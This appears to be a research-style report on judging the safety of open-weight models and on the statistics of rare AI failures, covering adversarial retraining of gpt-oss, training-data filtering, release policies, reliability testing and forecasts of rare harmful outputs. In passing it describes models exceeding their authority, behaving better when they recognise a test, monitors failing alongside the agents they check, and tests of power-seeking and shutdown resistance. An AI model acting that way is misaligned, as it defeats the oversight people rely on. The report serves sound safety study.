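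The released model scored zero on written questions about the stages of making a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the biology training, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%, though it was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. Compared with a version of o3 that had no refusals, the retrained model scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit, the retrained gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold.

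The cybersecurity training hardly helped. The retrained model did slightly better on professional challenges, but the difference could have been chance, and it still scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

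OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the model. They are much better evidence than a refusal rate, because they measure what the model could do after an attacker retrained it. However, the comparisons with other models are biased in both directions. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models, which made it look more dangerous beside them than it probably was. But in biology they compared it with a version of o3 that outsiders couldn't get, as an upper limit on what an attacker might extract from o3 by tricking it. This made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition to what attackers could already do.

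A "worst case" estimate also depends on the methods available when it was made. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and fairly small sets of training examples, and noted that better ones might make the model more capable. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can retrain it with the methods of 2027. OpenAI can repeat the test then, but it can't withdraw the model in response to the result.

Wallace and colleagues warn that small marginal risks can add up, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well. Suppose the best open model has a danger level of 100 on some scale, and a company may publish a new model if it raises the level by no more than 5%. If ten companies in turn each raised it by 5%, the level would reach about 163. The researchers also expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace.

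### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

If attackers can retrain a published model, a developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing material related to biological weapons from the pre-training data. Safeguards added after pre-training tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it, and in earlier studies, at most a few hundred steps of further training had consistently undone them.

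The filter worked in two stages. A simple program searched each document for words from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. If a document contained two or more of the words, a small neural network read it and decided whether to discard it. Over 90% of documents didn't need this second stage, so the whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers left out the neural network and discarded every document with two or more listed words, about 8% of the pre-training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data and compared them.

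The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological threats, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, where random guessing would score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their knowledge of other subjects showed no measurable loss.

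The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not teach the models the missing subject. The same training quickly wore away another safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Businesses often retrain open models for their own purposes and could remove such a safeguard by accident.

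OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data, removing roughly half of several biological datasets, but saw no substantial effect when it compared the model with o4-mini. A likely reason for the difference is that half the documents on a subject still contain most of its facts, in which case a partial filter gives very little protection.

When the researchers gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well, so an attacker with a search tool could supply the knowledge they lacked. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the document could also read it without the model's help. That is true of simple facts, but a capable model might still help someone combine facts from many documents. Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using supplied documents, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used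 both retraining and supplied documents.

The attacks were also small. Each one took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, far less than the budget Wallace and colleagues imagined. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run thousands more. They think the real obstacle may be a shortage of good training examples, since the 24,453 papers and the test that came with them cost over $200,000 to assemble. Their models were also much weaker than leading open ones, and the results may not carry over to larger models.

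Filtering training data seems to work for specialised knowledge but much less well for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which removing abusive text sometimes made models easier to provoke. A model can learn a fact about a virus from a document that states it, but it doesn't learn to exceed its authority that way. Cyberattack skills are also hard to filter out, because many of them are used in ordinary programming.

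### A rehearsal of several months

The strongest closed models usually reach a given level of ability before any open model does, which gives people some time to see the effects of that ability while a company can still withdraw it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Mozilla got a similar figure from METR's time horizons. The gap is generally wider in cybersecurity, where UK AISI compared open models with earlier closed ones and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an estimate in October.

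| Measure | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task, Mozilla, 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, UK AISI, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public tests underestimate it by almost half compared with private ones. Developers can train on public test questions or choose models that do well on them. But according to the analysis, private tests can make open models look worse than they are, because testers often use outside companies to host the models and the hosting can be poor.

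Some people expect the gap between open and closed models to close. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which can currently complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast could easily be wrong, because developers who are behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, and they lose this advantage as they catch up. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag had grown slightly from an earlier figure of three months.

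A company can learn a good deal about misuse in a few months. Suppose a closed model has a million sessions a day, and one in ten million involves a new kind of attack. Over four months there will be about 12 such sessions. If monitoring detects one in five, the company has a 91% chance of discovering the attack before an equally capable open model appears. No test before release could find something so rare by chance. Anthropic has caught misuse this way. CBS News reports that the company discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards.

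Defenders with access to a strong closed model can also use the lag between closed and open models to search their own software for the holes that attackers will later find with an open one. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for this reason. It measured some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen in two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of six or seven months would bring the same abilities to open models in October or November, though UK AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat those jumps.

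When an ability becomes available in an open model, it may also become much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models could solve reliably, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated the cost of the open DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 45 independent attempts have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A defender who watched only the closed model might therefore expect too few attacks.

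The rehearsal is much less informative about the open model's own faults. Two models of equal ability may behave quite differently because their developers trained them on different data and rewarded different things. A year of experience with Claude can show what people try to do with a model of that strength, but not whether a model from Z.ai will mislead its users. The first condition for learning from use is that the next system resembles the present one, and here the resemblance is much stronger in abilities than in tendencies.

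### Publishing later, or publishing less

A developer can give its model a trial period by offering it through an interface before publishing the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026 with a promise to publish the weights later that month. In the meantime, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's cyber abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed far below the most recent leading models. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was stronger than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

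Eleven days is long enough to run prepared tests but too short for most research on misuse. Use through an interface also can't show what people will do once they can retrain the model. Because Moonshot had already announced the release date for the weights, the interval was more a preview than a trial the model might fail.

A longer delay would be more useful. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that leading American companies publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have assessed the risks. In return, competition law would allow the companies to cooperate on security. The think tank mainly wants American companies to compete with Chinese models, which dominate open publication. But if a company published a model only after a year of closed use, it would already have monitored that model, and would have evidence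 of how it tends to behave as well as what it can do. It would still have to test what retraining could add. Users would also always get last year's model, while Chinese companies offered newer ones.

Meta now publishes the weights of some models and keeps others closed. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an interface. In August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives Muse Glimmer as an example of a model small enough to run on a personal device. Publishing only smaller models is a reasonable precaution while they are much weaker than large ones, but it has to be temporary if Wallace and colleagues are right that small open models may also become dangerous.

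*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that the degree of openness should depend on demonstrated safety. In December 2026 DeepSeek, which became famous by giving its models away, adopted a policy along these lines. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Inc. Russia describes its three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately in each area:

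| Level | Ability in the area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open models, but below the best closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an ethics committee, possibly with release in stages |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Proof of a sufficient safety margin |

If DeepSeek can't demonstrate the margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or restrict some abilities. Approval to offer a model online doesn't cover publishing it. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also plans to test candidates for publication with its online protections switched off. That is closer to what a downloader will have, though a determined attacker would also retrain the model, as OpenAI's researchers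 did with gpt-oss.

The levels resemble marginal risk written as a company rule, and they share its weakness, which is that they compare each model with competitors that keep improving. A model that DeepSeek had to hold back at L3 in December 2026 could fall to L1 a year later because other companies had published stronger ones, even though the model itself had become no safer. Several companies with the same policy could also make it permissible for one another to publish increasingly capable models, without any of them breaking its own rules. A fixed limit on what a published model may be able to do would prevent this, and DeepSeek's safety margin could serve as one if the company defined it by the harm a model could cause.

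## Why passing tests says little about rare failures

DeepSeek's policy requires it to prove a safety margin before publishing its strongest models. A developer with such a requirement will naturally cite the tests a model has passed. Those tests are good evidence that the model has no common faults, but even a very large number of them proves little about rare ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model goes through *n* independent tests without failing. Its failure rate *p* may still be above zero, because a model that fails occasionally can have a lucky run. Statisticians ask how high the rate could be before such a run became implausible, and they usually draw the line at a 5% chance. The chance of a clean run is, as before, (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the highest plausible rate is the one for which:

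**(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and therefore:

***p* ≈ 3/*n***

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 tests without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

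| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The rule gives an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be much lower. A model with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This doesn't mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe about the model before they tested it.

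A single failure during the tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Missed failures also raise the limit. If the grader notices only one failure in five, the limit after a run with no detected failures is 15/*n*.

### When the rare failure is the expensive one

Suppose failure A happens once in 1,000 uses and does 1 unit of harm, while failure B happens once in 10 million uses and does a million units. The average harm per use is 0.001 units from A and 0.1 units from B, so B is a hundred times worse. But 10,000 tests will show A about ten times and have only a 0.1% chance of showing B.

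A developer who fixed A would raise the model's score from 99.9% to 100% and remove about 1% of the expected harm. The developer would have to reduce B's rate to one in a billion to bring its expected harm down to A's original level. Demonstrating that rate would take three billion tests without a failure.

Software engineers have often had good reason to ignore very rare faults. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, so engineers who want fewer failures should repair the common fault first.

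That advice assumes failures do similar amounts of damage. If one of the 5,000-year faults does more than 1,000 times as much damage as the five-year fault, it deserves attention first. The 5,000 years also refer to the operation of a single copy, so with a million copies running, the same fault would appear about 200 times a year. Zhao therefore treats reliability and safety as separate claims, and says a safety claim needs its own analysis of hazards and threats.

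### Aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they began to let computers control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers running one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

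Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether testers could save time by repairing each fault as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. This cycle of testing and repair is iterative development in its simplest form. They used data from an experiment in which one program still failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair, but on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from tens of thousands of years to several hundred thousand.

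Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing first reveals the faults that cause failures most often, so each repair leaves behind faults that are harder to find and whose removal improves the program less. In one control system they examined, the 130th failure came after about 12 times as much total running time as the 40th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

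They also derived a simple formula for a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, when nothing else is known about it. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

***t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)**

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. Anyone who wants to be highly confident that failures are very rare must therefore have most of that confidence before the test begins.

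Computing has since become much cheaper, so testers can simulate far more hours of operation. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that this had helped, but pointed out that doubts about the simulation, and about the program that judges the results, then matter more. Developers of language models have much the same problem. They can send a model a million questions fairly cheaply, but judging a million long answers correctly is harder.

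### Self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more frequent, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the car matches human drivers on that measure.

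In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, Strigini (2025) quotes Derek Jones's objection to the assumption of 100 cars. Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace they would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock wanted to know whether anyone could show that a car was safe before allowing it on the roads in large numbers. Jones's fleet would instead show whether a car already in mass use had turned out to be safe.

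Iterative deployment can produce evidence that testing can't, provided that somebody detects the failures. A popular chatbot could be used three billion times in three days, far faster than any fleet of cars could drive that many miles. For failure B, though, the evidence would come only when the harm occurred.

### Four reasons AI is harder to test

The rule of three assumes that testers draw their questions at random from those users will ask, but real tests rarely come close to this. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. It would be right about 87% of the time for a user who asked the easier kind nine-tenths of the time, but only about 59% for a user with the opposite mixture. In another study Zhao cites, changing the format of the questions but not their meaning changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

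A test can miss a failure completely if it leaves out the kind of use that causes it. Suppose the test leaves out a kind of use that makes up 1 in 100 uses, and the model fails in 1 in 100 of those. The model then fails once in 10,000 uses overall, but testers could ask a billion questions of other kinds without finding the failure. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use.

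Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail, covers some of these gaps. But red teamers choose hard cases, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter the fault. Zhao compares this to the difference between a driving lesson, where an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and a driving test. Testers can correct for choosing hard cases if they know how common each kind of case is in real use, but they often don't.

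Failures also tend to occur together. If testers write 50 scenarios and reword each one 20 times, they have 1,000 questions. But if the model treats all 20 wordings alike, they have effectively run only 50 tests, and the upper limit on its failure rate is 6%, not 0.3%. Wording does sometimes matter, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between.

Copies of a model make this worse because they all have the same weights and can fail together, whereas one human driver falling asleep doesn't make the others fall asleep. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, a misleading web page spreads widely and makes every copy of an AI agent that reads it act dangerously, including any copies that are supposed to check the others' work. Passing a million tests on an ordinary day would be no better evidence about this fault than passing one.

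Using different systems as checks helps less than it might seem because they can fail in the same situations. A model might do something harmful once in 1,000 tasks, and a separate monitor might miss one harmful act in 1,000. If the two fail independently, harm should get through once in a million tasks, but if the same unusual situations cause both to fail, it could get through almost once in 1,000. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A likely reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult, so people who work separately still make mistakes on them.

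Attackers cause a different problem because they choose their inputs. Jones and colleagues found that a model may give a harmful answer to a question it usually refuses if someone asks often enough. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer one time in 100. A random test might never include that prompt, but an attacker who has found it can send it 300 times and have a 95% chance of at least one success, which is the rule of three in reverse. A low average failure rate among ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to the danger from attackers.

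### What a new version inherits

Iterative development adds another difficulty, because a test directly measures only the version tested. Suppose version 1 of a model has completed 300 million tasks without a certain failure. It probably fails this way no more than once in 100 million tasks. The developer then retrains the model to make its answers shorter. Version 2 has completed no tasks, so the rule of three on its own gives no useful limit on its failure rate.

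Version 1's record is still some evidence about version 2, because the two may share most of their training and the filters around them may be unchanged. If the developer could be certain that version 2 fails no more often than version 1, all 300 million tasks would count for both. But the retraining may have affected the behaviour in question. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, exceeded its authority, although its predecessor had never done so in OpenAI's test. The earlier evidence therefore counts only in part for each new version, and it counts less the more the change could have affected the failure.

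Changes other than retraining matter too. Zhao lists changes to the model's standing instructions, the documents it can search, its filters and the software that directs requests to different models. Past results may also lose their relevance if users start bringing new kinds of work, even if the developer has changed nothing.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that repairing a fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make the system. They see no way to become confident in a repair except by running the repaired system for a long time. They cite evidence that the reliability of some large programs eventually stops improving, at the point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

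Supporters of small steps want frequent releases that differ little from each other, but gathering evidence about rare failures requires keeping each version in use for a long time. Suppose a developer carefully checks a million tasks a day. If it replaces the model every 60 days, each version can complete 60 million tasks without a failure, which supports an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 20 million. If it replaces the model every six days, that limit is only one in two million. Smaller changes make up for this only if the developer has good reason to think that results from earlier versions still apply.

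Simply adding the old results to the new ones can be dangerous. Suppose version 1 completed 300 million tasks without failure, and version 2 fails three times in its first million. The combined failure rate is about one in 100 million, but version 2's own results suggest about three in a million. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) describes the same problem, in which more data on an old system makes estimates slower to approach the new system's true failure rate. It recommends estimating the effect of the change itself, which requires expert judgement.

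A company's general record also provides too little assurance that its next model will be safe, even if its methods have produced ten safe models in a row. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, someone who began with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, or about 92%, which would be reassuring for a new word processor but not for a model whose failure could kill many people. The calculation also assumes that each project is equally likely to succeed, which is probably too optimistic if each model is more capable than the last.

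### How much prior evidence can buy

Reliability engineers reply that testers always know something about a system beforehand. A car maker has simulated its car, inspected the design and perhaps added a simple emergency brake before the first road test. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses this knowledge as a probability, called a prior, and updates it as test results come in. But the usual methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, so an assessor who knows only that the car is probably very safe has to invent the rest. When there are few or no failures, the invented part can determine the answer.

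Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. Any conclusion that holds under that prior also holds under every other prior consistent with them.

They apply it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, a good car is exactly 100 times safer and a bad one is only just worse than a human, because a larger difference would show up sooner. The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Over 69 million miles, a good car has a more than 99% chance of causing no deaths, and a bad car has about a 47% chance.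 Driving that distance without causing a death therefore roughly doubles the odds, to 19 to 1, so the car needs only a quarter of the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

| What the assessor believes before the road test | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Kalra and Paddock) | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than people | 69 million |
| 10% confident of the same | 476 million |

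The method can also make tests harder to pass. In the last row, a doubtful assessor needs more miles than the rule of three requires. No number of clean miles will justify a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer, because the assessor began with no grounds for believing that.

Zhao and colleagues then suppose that the maker replaces version A with version B after 69 million clean miles. The number of additional miles B needs depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

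| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B needs without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of only one in 100 means that B needs 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, even though the assessor has more information than before. The assessor began with 90% confidence in A's design, but for B has only 80% confidence in the comparison with A, and A's miles provide no evidence about a fault that the update introduced. If the assessor had equally strong independent evidence about B's design, they could assess B from scratch, and it would need only 69 million miles.

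This is the most useful reply to the reset problem because it turns a vague claim that two versions are similar into a number that critics can dispute. For AI, the difficulty is justifying that number. Zhao and colleagues expect much of the prior confidence in a car to come from simple safety systems that don't depend on machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional means. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a sandbox with no internet connection, or a rule that stops an agent from making payments. But it would be much harder to defend 99% confidence that further training had not made a language model more deceptive. Strigini, who helped develop the method, still thinks that strong claims are hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

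Engineers have also connected the method to staged release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the operator adds cars to a fleet only as its clean record supports a prediction that it will stay clean for a limited period, so few cars run while the evidence is weak. An AI company could set the stages of a release this way, but it would have to reconsider them whenever it changed the model.

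When engineers can't feasibly gather enough evidence that software is safe, they can design its surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on the software being nearly perfect. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British nuclear guidelines didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that needed greater safety had to have separate protection. An AI developer can likewise restrict what an agent may do without approval, so that a failure too rare for tests to find would be too limited to cause a disaster.

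## Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A developer who records only whether a model passed each test discards useful information. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that got a safe answer once may still have some probability of getting a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues measured this probability for every query in a small test. They found that the highest probabilities grow fairly regularly as the number of queries increases, so a developer can forecast failures that the test was too small to show.

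Testing a model once on each request can miss harmful answers that it gives only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models that their developers had trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled words randomly, as is usual, and received each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to about 18%.

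### A straight line through the ten worst queries

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that sending it once in a new conversation produces a specified behaviour. A developer can estimate it by sending the query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the developer can find its probability with much less computation, because the model computes a probability for every possible next word. For example, if a sentence has ten words and the model gives each a probability of 1/4 given the words before it, the whole sentence has a probability of (1/4)^10, or about one in a million, which the developer can calculate without generating a million answers.

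Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain worse ones. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

**ψ = −log(−log *p*)**

The score spreads out very small probabilities so that a developer can compare them, and no score, however high, converts back into a probability above 100%. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

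**log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b***

In a deployment of *n* queries, the worst should score about as high as the level that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the forecast:

**ψ = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a***

Every tenfold increase in queries therefore raises the top score by the same amount, which means that −log *p* shrinks by the same fraction each time. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Between them, −log *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Continuing the line gives the last two rows:

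| Queries | −log *p* for the worst | Score ψ | Elicitation probability of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures, and the rule of three would have given only an upper limit on the failure rate. The more specific forecast is that a set of 100,000 such queries probably includes one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

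Small differences in the measurements change the forecast considerably. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 0.002%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 0.13%, but if that probability were 0.05%, the forecast would be 10%. Fitting the line to the ten worst queries reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because another sample of 1,000 would have a different ten.

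The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family here by analogy with the regular way language models improve during training. Because this is only an analogy, the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

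### Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries (1.7% in the example). It matters most when somebody can find the worst query and send it repeatedly.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, the line reaches 10% at about 2.6 million queries, so roughly one query in 2.6 million would produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time.

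The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when users send each of the *n* queries once:

**1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)**

Aggregate risk can be high even if every query looks harmless. If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the worst-query risk is 0.01% but the aggregate risk is 63%, and blocking the ten worst queries would hardly reduce it.

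### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that didn't refuse such tasks wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological substances, and the researchers discarded queries that already contained a key part of the answer. In most tests, they measured how likely a model was to give a particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

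They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the top ten. The table gives the typical factor by which each method missed, calculated from their average logarithmic errors:

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | Nearly 50 times | About 240 times |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
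| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | About 20 times | Over 300 times |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | About 11 times | About 13,000 times |

The bell curve does badly because its fit depends mostly on typical queries, which are a poor guide to extreme ones. It also underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. An underestimate may lead a company to release a model it should have repaired.

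A factor of 50 is still a large error. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 or so on average. The method seems to be usually right to within a factor of ten but otherwise badly wrong, and a developer can't tell beforehand which forecasts will be wrong. Larger samples helped. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

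Counting only one exact sentence as a failure is too narrow, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller but more compute-intensive test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking whether the key word appeared anywhere. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, partly because these probabilities were much higher and left less room for error. Sometimes no query in the sample produced the key word more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of such cases.

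To test forecasts of misaligned actions, the researchers generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, resist being switched off or move its own weights elsewhere. The worst-case forecasts missed by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve forecasts. When nothing in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. A model may also act differently from how it answers a question with two written options.

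None of these tests covered more than a 1,000-fold increase in the number of queries. A company that tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion needs to forecast across a million-fold increase. Jones and colleagues think their method would extend that far, because the line continues only a little further on a logarithmic scale. But the further the line is extended, the more any error in its slope throws off the forecast.

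### Making rare answers common

The expensive part of the method is measuring small elicitation probabilities when the harmful answer could take any form. If a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 100,000 attempts to see ten of them, and that is for a single query. Importance sampling, an old statistical technique, reduces the cost. The developer samples from a modified model that misbehaves often, then corrects for the modification. Each harmful answer *x* counts with a weight of:

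***P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)**

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model would give answer *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the modified model would. Suppose the modified model gives harmful answers in 250 of 500 attempts, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. From those 500 attempts, we estimate that the original model gives harmful answers at a rate of 250 / 5,000 / 500, or one in 10,000.

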